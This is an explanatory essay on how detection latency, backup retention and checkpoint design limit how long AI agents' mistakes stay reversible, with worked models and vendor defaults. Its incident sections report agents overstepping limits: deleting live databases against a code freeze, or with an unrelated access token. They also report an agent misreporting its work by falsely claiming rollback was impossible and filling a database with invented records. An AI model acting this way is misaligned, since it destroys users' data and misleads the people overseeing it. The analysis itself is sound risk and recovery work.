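# Detection latency and the time limit on reversing AI agents' mistakes

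## What it takes to reverse a mistake in time

Detection latency is the time between a fault entering a system and someone able to act recognising that something is wrong. Database engineers, security teams and auditors have long dealt with it, and it now matters for AI agents too. These are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, such as editing files, running commands, changing database records or sending messages. Agents get some of those actions wrong, often without lasting harm, because a person can put things back as they were. But that requires an intact earlier version, and it works only while people have done little that relies on the wrong one. Both conditions become less likely to hold as time passes, so a change that anyone could have reversed on the day it was made can be permanent six weeks later, even if nobody has touched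 it since.

### Why agents act first

The stricter arrangement is prior approval, in which a person consents to each action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for consent before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that these requests slow the work, since a user cannot start a large task and walk away.

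People also stop reading approval requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them, though this is weak evidence on its own because most of the commands are probably harmless and should be approved. The company's experiment is stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command (nothing dangerous ever ran). Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published this to justify moving its users to an automated checker, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers at work may well do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session seems more likely to apply to them too.

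Many experienced users had already chosen to approve fewer of an agent's actions in advance and to correct it afterwards instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of newer users' sessions ran with no manual approval, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

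An agent's mistake can be corrected afterwards only while there is still a way to reverse it. In the same study, a language model rated nearly a million individual actions, each in isolation, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Ratings made this way can identify actions that are irreversible from the start, but not those that become irreversible later.

### From onset to repair

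Onset is the moment the agent makes the harmful change, whether or not anyone can see it. The first visible sign, such as an empty page, a total that does not add up, or a customer's complaint, appears some time later. Detection happens when someone able to act recognises that sign as evidence of a mistake, which can be later still.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a case in which a user asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. It destroyed the files by moving them one by one to a folder that did not exist, then listed the old folder to check the result. The agent took the empty folder as confirmation of success, but the user realized that his files were gone.

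Reversing a detected mistake takes diagnosis and repair. Diagnosis means finding out which change did the damage, how far it reached, and which saved copy is the last one made before the error entered the data. Repair means putting the good data back and checking it. Both are slow in a large system. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, warns that restoring data probably takes as long as backing it up did. It also gives the example of a service with one full backup from three years ago and a daily backup of changes since then. A full restore has to work through more than 1,000 backups in order, and each adds a risk of failure.

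These stages add up to two durations. Detection latency, L, runs from onset to detection. Response time, R, runs from detection until the repair is complete. The reversal window, W, is the time after onset during which someone can still undo the harm at acceptable cost. Reversal succeeds when

L + R ≤ W.

If the window is 30 days and the repair takes three, someone has to notice the mistake within 27. L and R differ from one mistake to the next, so a designer can only estimate the chance of meeting the condition. Engineers commonly plan around two other figures, the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective. *Data Integrity*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, defines the first as how much data an organisation can lose in a failure and the second as how long it takes to get the data back. Neither limits how long a fault may go unnoticed.

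The words "at acceptable cost" matter because W covers the harm as well as the data, and restoring the data does not always undo the harm. Engineers at Google describe an email provider whose users lost access to their mail for more than a week. The provider announced that the mail was gone for good, then found several days later that it could recover everything. By then angry users had settled into other accounts, so the provider had missed the window even though it recovered the data.

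### How the window closes

Whether W is an hour or a year depends first on what copies exist. The common kinds, and the ways of using them, are these:

- A backup is a copy of data, kept apart from the live system, that someone can load back into it.
- A snapshot is a frozen image of the data at one moment, often on the same storage as the original, which makes it quick to take and quick to restore.
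- A replica is a second live copy that receives every change to the first, usually within seconds, so that another machine can take over if one fails.
- A log is a running record of changes in the order in which they happened.
- Point-in-time recovery uses a backup plus a log of later changes to rebuild a database as it stood at a chosen past moment.
- A checkpoint is a saved state of a system or task to which a user can return it.
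- Soft delete hides an item and keeps it recoverable for a set period.

Most of these have a retention period, which is how long the system keeps them before removing them.

A mistake can become irreversible in three ways. One is that the clean copies expire. Organisations choose a retention period partly on cost, and the system deletes the last clean copy on schedule whether or not anyone has noticed the error. Google's engineers observe that people quickly notice when a whole database empties, while a gradual loss may take days to come to the right person's attention. Repairing a gradual loss therefore requires older copies.

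The good copies can also suffer the same damage as the original. A replica offers no protection because it receives the bad change along with the good ones, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. A set of backups degrades more slowly. Every backup made after the error began contains the wrong data, and as older backups expire, the faulty ones make up a growing share of those that remain.

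A mistake can also become harder to reverse when other people and systems act on the result. Nobody can make a recipient unread a misdirected email, as Vanlightly notes, and corrupted records can trigger actions in downstream systems. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a rollback product for agents, says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and anything else outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. A compensating action, which offsets the original action without erasing it, may still be possible, such as a refund for a payment. It often costs more than an undo would have, and it may need the other party's cooperation.

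W is whichever of these comes first, but they differ in how much a responder can do about them. A retention period has a known length, and whoever detects the error can extend it immediately by suspending the deletion of old copies. Other people's reliance on a wrong result has no fixed deadline, and each further reader, payment or decision makes the mistake a little harder to reverse.

### An empty database

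In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a freeze on changes and, by his own count, told the agent eleven times in capital letters to respect it. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The rule that the agent must ask permission was only an instruction that nothing in the system enforced. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the agent could reach live data because the development and live versions of the app shared one database.

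The loss was easy to notice. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* quotes the agent's message that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that the database now appeared empty. Lemkin posted about the loss on 18 July. When he asked about a rollback, the agent said one was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his 19 July statement that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune describes a manual recovery, but a Replit spokesperson also credited the service's checkpoints. The accounts give no exact times, but L and R together can hardly have exceeded a day or two, well within the seven days of history that Replit's *Data recovery* now gives as the default for a live database.

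The agent's false claim about rollback nearly prevented the recovery, according to SaaStr. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* found that Replit's quick-start documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. SaaStr writes that the agent had no access to the internal documentation on backups, and the spokesperson told IT Brew that it had hallucinated its answer. Replit has since made it search the documentation first. Had Lemkin gone on believing the claim, R would have kept growing until the saved states expired, and he would have lost data that could have been restored. Vanlightly concludes from such cases that the same confusion can lead an agent to do damage and spoil its attempt to repair it, so the means of recovery may have to sit outside the agent.

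Lemkin's second complaint drew less attention. He said the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and reports, and had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. False records take longer to notice than missing ones because a full table looks normal, even if everything in it is false. This is a silent error, one that produces no alarm or failure message when it occurs.

### A wrong price

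Suppose a manufacturer has an agent tidy its parts catalogue by merging duplicates and standardising descriptions. The agent also rounds the unit price from four decimal places to two in about five records a day, different ones each time. A part that costs €0.0349 is now listed at €0.03. The format is valid and the price looks ordinary, but a customer who orders 100,000 of them gets a bill for €3,000 instead of €3,490. The system makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. Invoices go out on day 30. On day 40, an accountant looking into a drop in margins finds the rounding.

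The example is invented, but people who run large data systems know the pattern. When Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries, the most challenging ones involved low-grade corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks to months after the faulty software was released. Skorikov (2021) calls this a slow bleed, in which one system writes bad data, others keep reading it, and daily losses too small to notice add up to a large total.

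On the day of each edit, the repair would have taken a minute. The previous night's backup held the old price and would go on holding it for another 29 days. A reviewer who rated all 200 edits one by one, as the agent made them, would have called every one reversible, and would have been right. By day 40 they have come apart into groups:

| Edits made on | Records | Backup with the old price | Invoice sent | What the repair takes |
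|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 50 | Gone | Yes | Find the old price elsewhere, then correct the invoices |
| Days 11–30 | 100 | Still there | Yes | Restore the price, then correct the invoices |
| Days 31–40 | 50 | Still there | No | Restore the price |

A simple undo now works for only a quarter of the records, and only one record at a time. The oldest surviving backup, from the night of day 10, already contains 50 wrong prices, so the company could not restore a clean copy of the whole catalogue even if it were willing to lose a month of good work. It has to fetch each old price from the backup made the night before that edit. For the 100 records in the middle row, invoices have already gone out, so the company also has to send corrected bills and hope that customers pay the difference.

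Meanwhile R is still running. The system deletes another backup each night, so if diagnosis takes six days and nobody suspends the deletions, another 30 records lose their old price. A log that stored the previous value at every change would let the company restore all of the prices, though not the invoices, if it kept the log longer than its backups.

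## Calculating the chance of noticing in time

Two identical mistakes can have very different latencies. A buyer may notice one rounded price the same afternoon, while another might stay in the catalogue for a year because nobody orders the part. A calculation therefore has to treat the latency L as a random variable. If the window W and the response time R are fixed, the chance of reversing a mistake in time is the probability that L is at most W − R.

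### Why the tail matters more than the median

Suppose people notice half of an agent's errors within 14 days, and set R to zero for simplicity. The share of errors still unnoticed after a 30-day window could be almost anything up to a half, because the median doesn't depend on how long the slower half take to notice. The share depends on the tail of the distribution, the part that covers unusually long latencies.

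The two standard curves below both have a median of 14 days and show how much the tail can vary. Under an exponential distribution, an undiscovered error has the same chance of being discovered every day, here about 5%, however long it has been there. Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 2 for that logarithm, about two thirds of errors are discovered between day 2 and day 103.

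| Time since onset | Still unnoticed, exponential | Still unnoticed, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 95% | 91% |
| 30 days | 23% | 35% |
| 60 days | 5% | 23% |
| 90 days | 1% | 18% |
| 365 days | About 1 in 70 million | 5% |

In the first week, people catch slightly more errors in the lognormal case than in the exponential case, but over longer periods they catch fewer. Doubling the window from 30 days to 60 catches most of the remaining errors in the exponential case but only a third of them in the lognormal case. To catch 95% of errors, a company would need a window of 61 days in the exponential case and 376 days in the lognormal case.

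The curves also differ for errors that have already gone unnoticed for a long time. If latency is exponential, there is an even chance that someone will find a 30-day-old unnoticed error within another 14 days, the same as on the day it was made. If latency is lognormal, the chance doesn't reach even for another 60 days, because an error that has lasted a month is probably one that nobody is in a position to see.

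Response time matters much less in this example. Allowing three days for the repair raises the 30-day failure rates only from 23% to 26% and from 35% to 37%.

The lognormal figures use a spread chosen for illustration, but a long tail of some kind seems likely for agents. A long tail appears whenever a process produces both errors that people see immediately and errors that nobody is looking for, and an agent can make both kinds, such as an empty page and a rounded price. For comparison, detection latency has been measured for network intrusions as dwell time, the period an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects them.

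### How far back a set of copies reaches

Much of the mathematics for calculating whether a clean copy remains comes from supercomputing, where jobs run for days and faulty hardware sometimes corrupts a calculation without stopping it. The machine saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. A crash is obvious at once, so the job can resume from the latest checkpoint, but a silent error may have corrupted several checkpoints by the time it is noticed. Lu, Zheng and Chien (2013), in *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?*, modelled this problem and concluded that a system may need from two to more than a dozen checkpoints to cover an acceptable share of errors. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, corrected one of the model's formulas and derived the risk of having no clean checkpoint left when the system keeps a fixed number of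 them.

Suppose a system saves a copy every T days and keeps the latest k, so each copy lasts kT days. When an error occurs, the last clean copy is g days old. If someone detects the error L days later, that copy still exists only if g + L is less than kT. Since g is at most T, the copy is certain to exist whenever L is less than (k − 1)T. The chance that a detected error predates every kept copy is therefore at most the chance that L is (k − 1)T or more.

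That bound holds for any distribution of L. If L is exponential with mean m, it becomes

exp(−(k − 1)T/m).

With a mean latency of 10 days, three common arrangements compare as follows:

| Copies kept | Guaranteed reach, (k − 1)T | Chance that no clean copy is left, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hourly | 23 hours | 91% |
| 7 daily | 6 days | 55% |
| 35 daily | 34 days | 3% |

The hourly scheme has more than three times as many copies as the weekly one but is far worse at recovering from an error that takes a long time to notice. Saving more often while keeping the same number of copies shortens the period they cover, but it also reduces how much good work is lost when someone notices an error quickly.

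Aupy and colleagues found the same effect in a supercomputer example. Their machine has 100,000 components, has an error about every nine hours, detects each one after an average of about 18 minutes, and keeps three checkpoints. When a checkpoint takes ten minutes to save, the most efficient interval between checkpoints is around 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every clean copy during a ten-day job is 1 in 2,617. When they made saving and recovery ten times faster, the most efficient interval fell below 35 minutes and the risk rose to 1 in 2. To reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000, an operator would have to space the checkpoints about 111 minutes apart, which would raise wasted computing time from just under 10% to 15%.

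The 3% figure for 35 daily copies applies to a single error and assumes that latency follows an exponential distribution. If an agent makes 50 independent hidden errors in a year, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed until no clean copy remains is as high as 82%. An exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days has a median of about 7. If latency were instead lognormal with that median and the spread used earlier, 35 daily copies could fail for 21% of errors.

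The copies can be unevenly spaced. Aupy and colleagues suggest, as a subject for further work, keeping some older checkpoints instead of the most recent ones. Seven copies aged roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 days would reach back two months. Recovery would be coarser, though. To undo an error made 17 days ago, the user would have to restore the 32-day-old copy and recover two weeks of good work some other way.

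### How often to save a copy

When storage is unlimited and nothing expires, the choice of T comes down to wasted time. If saving a copy takes time C, a job that saves every T spends a fraction C/T of its time on saving. If errors arrive every μ on average, each one also destroys the work done since the last save, which averages T/2, so the fraction lost this way is T/(2μ). Saving more often raises the first cost and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when

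T = √(2Cμ),

a result that J. W. Young published in 1974. With the ten-minute checkpoints and nine-hour error spacing of the supercomputer example, it gives about 100 minutes.

The mean detection latency, m, does not change the best interval between saves, T. Aupy and colleagues proved this, correcting a formula by Lu, Zheng and Chien that replaced μ with μ + m and so called for less frequent saving as mean latency grew. Everything the machine computes between an error's onset and its detection is lost, whatever the value of T. Latency therefore adds a fixed amount to the time lost to each error, much like extra downtime, and leaves the best T unchanged. The result is exact for exponential distributions, and for others it is an approximation that needs latency to be short compared with the time between errors.

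Someone backing up an agent's work can therefore decide separately how often to make copies and how long to keep them. The frequency depends on the resources each copy takes and how much good work the user is prepared to redo, while the retention time depends on the tail of L. If storage is limited, the two decisions affect each other, because k copies cover a shorter period when they are closer together. In that case, Aupy and colleagues recommend calculating the shortest interval that keeps the risk tolerable and using either that or the efficient interval, whichever is longer.

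### Checking a copy before keeping it

The calculation so far assumes that someone can tell which copy is the last clean one. Aupy and colleagues object to the Lu model on this point, because detecting an error does not reveal when it happened. A responder who doesn't know when it happened has to search. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (Montezanti, Rucci and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that runs every process twice and compares the results. When they differ, it restarts from the latest checkpoint. If the same disagreement returns, it goes back one checkpoint further, if necessary to the beginning. It cannot safely delete any checkpoint, because it might need any of them. If each copy can be tested directly, repeatedly halving the range of copies to search is faster, and 35 copies take at most six tests. With either method, the search time adds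 to R.

Some designs assume that errors are always detected in time. Akturk and Karpuzcu (2017), in *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing*, keep only two checkpoints because they assume no error stays hidden for longer than the interval between them. That may be reasonable for hardware with fast error detection, but when a person has to notice the mistake, it ignores every case where noticing takes longer than that interval.

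In the second model in Aupy and colleagues, the system tests the state before saving it. If the test passes, the new copy is known to be clean and the old one can be deleted. If it fails, the system returns to the previous copy, which passed its own test. No error can then remain hidden for longer than one interval, and one clean copy is always available. Each test takes time V. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, give the best interval as √(μ(C + V)). This formula doesn't have Young's factor of 2 because the test finds an error only at the end of the interval, so the system loses the whole interval instead of half of it. If a test takes less than a third as long as a save, running two extra tests between saves reduces the total time lost.

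When tests use more resources than saving copies, the system can instead save several copies for each test. If a test fails, it must go back through the untested copies, stopping no later than the last one saved right after a successful test.

All of this assumes a perfect test, but real tests miss some errors. *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors* (Benoit, Herault and colleagues, 2025) analyses a test that can miss a recent error but always catches one that has spread through D steps of the calculation, counting the step where it struck. A pass therefore confirms that the state D − 1 steps earlier was correct, but the current state may still contain an error. If the machine saves its state every D − 1 steps, it needs to keep only two copies. A pass confirms the previous copy, and after a failure the machine returns to the copy before that. If it saves more often,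 it needs to keep more copies.

In the simulations, the chance that the test catches an error at any given step made no measurable difference to the total running time, but the upper limit on latency, D, made a large difference. The tail matters here too, because the running time depends on the longest possible latency far more than on the typical one.

The same reasoning could apply to an agent's work. Suppose a monthly comparison with supplier contracts reliably exposes any wrong price that is at least a month old. A clean result on 1 June then shows that the catalogue's prices were correct on 1 May, and the company can delete everything older than the 1 May copy. But a test can rule out only the errors it checks for, and a format check would not catch the price of €0.03. A test result can also be misread, as when the Gemini agent took an empty folder as proof of success.

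### Hidden faults in mirrored storage

Mirroring keeps two live copies of data on separate disks, so that if one disk fails, the surviving copy can be used to rebuild the lost one. Undetected corruption undermines this protection, because if part of one copy has decayed and the other copy then fails, that part cannot be recovered. Baker, Shah and colleagues calculate how often this happens in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*.

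Their model has visible faults, such as the failure of a whole disk, and latent ones, such as a sector that has become unreadable without anyone trying to read it. Data is lost when a fault on the second copy arrives before the repair of the first. After a visible fault, the dangerous period is only the repair time. After a latent fault it is detection time plus repair time, or L + R. When latent faults are the more common kind, the mean time to data loss is approximately

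a × H² / (mean of L + R),

where H is the mean time between latent faults on a copy. The factor a is 1 if the copies fail independently and smaller if a fault on one makes a fault on the other more likely. One H in the numerator reflects how rarely the first fault occurs. The other reflects how unlikely a second fault is during the dangerous period, and a long detection time cancels that benefit.

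The worked example uses the specifications of a Seagate disk. Visible faults occur every 1.4 million hours on average, latent faults occur five times as often, and a repair takes 20 minutes.

| Arrangement | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No scrubbing | 32 years | 79% |
| Scrubbing three times a year | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| The same, with correlated faults (a = 0.1) | 613 years | 7.8% |

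Scrubbing means reading all the stored data at regular intervals to look for corruption. If a scrub finds every fault and faults occur at random moments, the mean detection time is half the interval between scrubs, and in this case that half is 1,460 hours. The repair takes only 20 minutes, so almost all of the dangerous period is spent waiting for the next scrub, and faster repairs would barely shorten it. A regular check that finds every fault also limits L to one interval, however long the tail of its distribution was before.

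The figures of 6,129 and 613 years come from the approximate formula, which leaves out the chance that a visible fault destroys the second copy. The full formula in the same paper gives about 5,100 years with independent faults.

Correlation between faults can greatly reduce the benefit of extra copies. Baker and colleagues took their correlation factor, a = 0.1, from earlier work and consider it conservative, since the true value could be as low as about two in a million. In their simplified formula for larger numbers of copies, which assumes instant detection, each additional copy multiplies the mean time to data loss by a times the ratio of the time between faults to the repair time. For this disk, each copy multiplies it by about four million if the copies are independent (a = 1), but only by about ten at the lowest value of a.

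The absolute numbers are not very reliable. *Mean time to meaningless*, by Greenan, Plank and Wylie, points out that a mean of 1,400 years, which one storage project had claimed, is of very little use to a buyer judging the risk during the ten years the system will be in use. The paper proposes instead estimating the amount of data lost over a stated period, by simulating many runs with realistic failure patterns. Rosenthal (2010), in *"Petabyte for a Century" Goes Main-Stream*, agreed, although he was one of Baker's co-authors. He added that even good simulations are probably optimistic, because real failures are correlated and the models leave out major causes of loss such as operator error. The comparison between rows is more reliable than any single row. Under the model's assumptions, three scrubs a year increase the expected lifetime roughly 190-fold.

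### Where the assumptions fail for agents

The exponential versions of these models assume that errors are independent, so one error doesn't make another more likely, and memoryless, so the past doesn't affect what happens next. Neither assumption is accurate even for hardware, and agents depart further from both. Greenan and colleagues cite field studies in which disk failures did not follow independent exponential distributions and unreadable sectors clustered in both time and position.

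An agent's errors often share a cause, as the rounded prices in the parts catalogue did. A shared cause can leave the average loss unchanged while making a total loss much more likely. At the 3% failure rate for 35 daily copies, a company with 50 independent errors can expect to lose the clean copy for one or two of them, and will almost certainly never lose all 50. If the errors all happen on the same day from the same cause and are discovered together, the company has a 97% chance of losing none of the clean copies and a 3% chance of losing them all. A shared cause can also help with detection, because someone who finds one rounded price will probably look for others. But by then, as in the catalogue, the clean copies for the earliest errors may be gone.

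Faults in the copies can also share a cause. Baker and colleagues warn that if one administrator controls every replica, a single human error can damage them all. An agent with permission to write to both the data and its backups poses the same risk. The model does not apply to an ordinary replica, because the replica receives the agent's bad change too. There is no wait before a second fault, and scrubbing by comparing the two disks would find no difference.

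The chance of detection also changes over time, so detection is not memoryless. A new piece of work gets most of its attention in the first hours, when the user reads the result. After that, the chance of discovery may be close to zero until something prompts another look, such as an invoice run, a quarterly report or an audit. A 30-day window may then be enough if the next such event falls on day 29, but not if it falls on day 31. An agent's error doesn't necessarily become easier to see as time passes, although the 2025 work on imperfect tests is based on the premise that errors do. Errors in a numerical calculation tend to grow as it continues, but a wrong price stays the same, and people may come to accept it as normal.

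Some errors are never found. Baker and colleagues leave undetectable faults out of their analysis, and an exponential L implies that every error is eventually found. If nobody ever notices 10% of an agent's errors, no retention period can bring the share left unrepaired below 10%. The models also cover only the clean copies and leave out consequences such as a customer having already paid the wrong invoice. Even with a 97% chance of recovering the data, the chance of undoing the harm may be much lower.

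Most of these objections do not apply to the general bound, the chance that L is (k − 1)T or more, because it does not require an exponential curve. A team could use its own records instead and count how many past errors took longer to surface than its copies reach back. But small samples are a poor guide to how often long delays occur. If a team has recorded 20 errors and all of them surfaced within 34 days, the true share that takes longer could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes the 20 are a fair sample of all errors, but the log cannot include errors that are still hidden.

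## How backups, deleted files and old versions are kept

A vendor's default setting often determines how far back a team's copies go. The defaults for common services range from five seconds to about a month, and most protect against only some kinds of mistake.

### What each kind of copy captures

Google Drive's trash is an example of soft delete, in which the system hides a deleted file for a set period and then removes it permanently. Google Cloud, which rents storage to businesses, does the same for stored files and the "buckets" that contain them. A trash folder doesn't help with a wrong price in a file, because the file still exists and only its contents have changed.

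Version history covers changes to a file's contents. Each save creates a new version, and the older ones stay available. But each file has its own history, so if an agent edits 200 files in one task, someone has to find and restore the right version of each.

Database vendors combine snapshots with a log of changes. RDS, the managed database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), takes a snapshot once a day and saves the transaction log. To return to 14:05 on Tuesday, RDS loads an earlier snapshot and replays the log up to that minute. According to AWS's *Introduction to backups*, a snapshot covers the whole database server rather than individual databases. To repair one table without losing everyone's later work, an engineer therefore has to restore a second copy of the server and transfer the old rows across. The log doesn't cover anything outside the database, such as files the agent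 deleted or messages it sent in the same task.

Data warehouses, which are databases built for analysis, often don't need a separate backup for recent changes. Actian's *Data Storage and Retention* describes how the company's own product keeps old data. The system always writes a new block of data instead of overwriting the old one, which it marks for deletion. A cleanup process removes the old block later, by default after at least 35 days. Snowflake and Google's BigQuery let users query a table as it stood before recent changes, a feature called time travel.

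Git, the version-control system most programmers use, stores a project as a series of commits, each a saved state of the files it tracks. Deleting or resetting a branch can leave commits that no branch refers to. A programmer can usually find them through a local log of which commits were checked out earlier, until those log entries expire and a cleanup removes the commits. Git generally cannot recover edits that nobody committed.

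Sent email has the shortest window, because "undo" works by delaying the message before it leaves. In Gmail the delay is five seconds by default (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*), and Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* still lists 30 seconds as the longest option. That is enough time for someone who notices a missing attachment while pressing send, but hardly enough for someone supervising an agent.

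### What agents' checkpoints miss

Coding agents make their own checkpoints, but these don't cover every change. Claude Code saves one before each instruction from the user, but Anthropic warns that it tracks only the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If the agent deletes or moves a file with a shell command, rewinding does not bring the file back. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* lists the same limit for another coding agent. Claude Code's rewind also does not restore linked files or most edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a task, and it usually does not undo changes made by the user or another session. Because Claude Code saves one checkpoint per instruction, a user who sets a long task and leaves has only one restore point for that task, at its start.

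According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Hermes Agent also takes a snapshot before shell commands that delete, move or overwrite files. But the feature is off by default, because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up storage. When it is on, it leaves out files above 10 MB, folders with more than 50,000 files, the contents of Git repositories nested inside the project, and any work the agent does inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files.

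Replit's checkpoints include the contents of a database, but Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* states that a rollback restores the database only if the user selects that extra option, and that the live database needs a separate point-in-time restore. A user who keeps the default options can end up running older code on current data.

### Current periods

Google stopped keeping files in Drive's trash indefinitely and set a 30-day limit, matching Gmail's (Google, 2020). Google's *Check activity & file versions* gives the limits on older file versions, and AWS's *Backup retention period* gives those on RDS backups.

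| What the service keeps | Default | Longest setting | Main gaps | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, undoing a sent message | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | Messages already delivered | Google, undated |
| Gmail and Drive trash | 30 days | 30 days | Changed contents | Google, 2020 |
| Drive, old versions of uploaded files | 30 days or 100 newer versions | No limit if marked "Keep forever" | Google Docs, Sheets and Slides, which have their own history | Google, undated |
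| Google Cloud Storage, soft delete | 7 days | 90 days | Buckets with the feature switched off | Google Cloud, undated |
| Amazon RDS, automated backups | 1 day if created by command or program, 7 days if created on the website | 35 days | Anything outside the database | AWS, March 2026 |
| Snowflake, time travel | 1 day | 90 days, on higher-priced plans | Changes outside the warehouse | Snowflake, 2025 |
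| BigQuery, time travel | 7 days | 7 days | Changes outside the warehouse | Google, 2025 |
| Git, unreferenced commits | Usually 30 days, then until the next cleanup | No limit | Edits never committed | Git, 2025 |
| Claude Code, checkpoints | Latest 100 per session, about 30 days | Adjustable | Shell commands, most subagents, linked files | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Hermes Agent, checkpoints | Off; if on, 20 per project and 7 days | Adjustable | Large files, nested repositories, containers | Nous Research, 2026 |

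None of the default retention periods would have been long enough to recover every price in the parts catalogue, where the accountant found the first errors after 40 days. The one-day default for RDS applies when someone creates the database from the command line or through a program, as an agent normally would.

### How a nominal period shrinks

After a mistake, a backup schedule guarantees a clean copy only for the retention period minus the gap between copies, because the last copy made before the mistake may already be one full gap old. Railway, which hosts apps and databases, offers daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89 (*Backups*). Those schedules guarantee a clean copy for 5, 20 and 59 days after a mistake.

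A limit on the number of versions can end the window much earlier. Drive may delete an old version once 100 newer ones exist. A person would take months to create that many versions of most files, but an agent that saves every five minutes would do so in a little over eight hours. Administrators can also set a lower limit. With Zoho's *File version settings*, they can keep as few as 10 versions of each file, and Zoho deletes the rest automatically.

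Storage limits have a similar effect. Hermes Agent keeps all its projects' checkpoints in one store capped at 500 MB. When the store is full, it deletes the oldest checkpoint from each project in turn, so heavy work on one project can shorten the history of another. Railway limits a manual backup to half the size of the volume, the virtual disk that holds the data. A customer whose disk is mostly full may therefore be unable to make a manual backup without buying more space or asking for a higher limit.

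Settings also change, sometimes without any action by the person who relies on them. Google's 2020 policy gave files already in the trash 30 more days, however long they had been there. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, announced that it would switch off Google Cloud's soft delete on the storage it manages, because it considered the feature unnecessary there and customers were paying for it. Users can also end the period early by emptying the trash, and they have a reason to, because Google counts trashed files against their storage allowance.

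### Backups that disappear with their database

The largest reduction happens when deleting a database also deletes its backups, so a retention period of 35 days can become zero at once. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that RDS removes automated backups in the same region unless the customer chooses to retain them, but keeps manual snapshots. Customers could not keep automated backups after deleting a database until AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) announced that option. Huawei Cloud's *Will the Backup Data File Be Retained* describes the same automatic removal and advises making a manual backup first.

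Retained backups keep expiring on the old schedule until none remain, according to AWS's *Retaining automated backups*. A final snapshot taken at deletion and the customer's own manual snapshots stay until someone deletes them.

#### DataTalks.Club

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes losing a database and its backups together on 26 February 2026. He founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

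Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then copied his old Terraform folder to the new machine, and didn't notice when the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, explaining that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted the live platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work.

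Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. According to Grigorev, that mistake produced the duplicates, but the live platform was not at risk until the old state file was in place.

Grigorev noticed at about 11 p.m., when he checked the platform and found it down. His console still listed the previous night's backup as an event, but he couldn't open it. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his cloud costs. About 40 minutes after his next request, AWS staff told him they had found a snapshot he couldn't see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev writes that the snapshot restored everything, although if it was the 2 a.m. snapshot, it would have lacked any homework submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion.

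AWS's documentation says that automated backups deleted with a database are unrecoverable, but it tells anyone who deletes a database by accident to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible" for up to six days. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night he restores one to a new database and runs a simple count to check that it works. This test would reveal an unusable backup but not a wrong value inside it.

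#### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that his company's software handles bookings and payments for car-rental firms. The agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume at Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

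According to Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups." The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it, then spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect cars.

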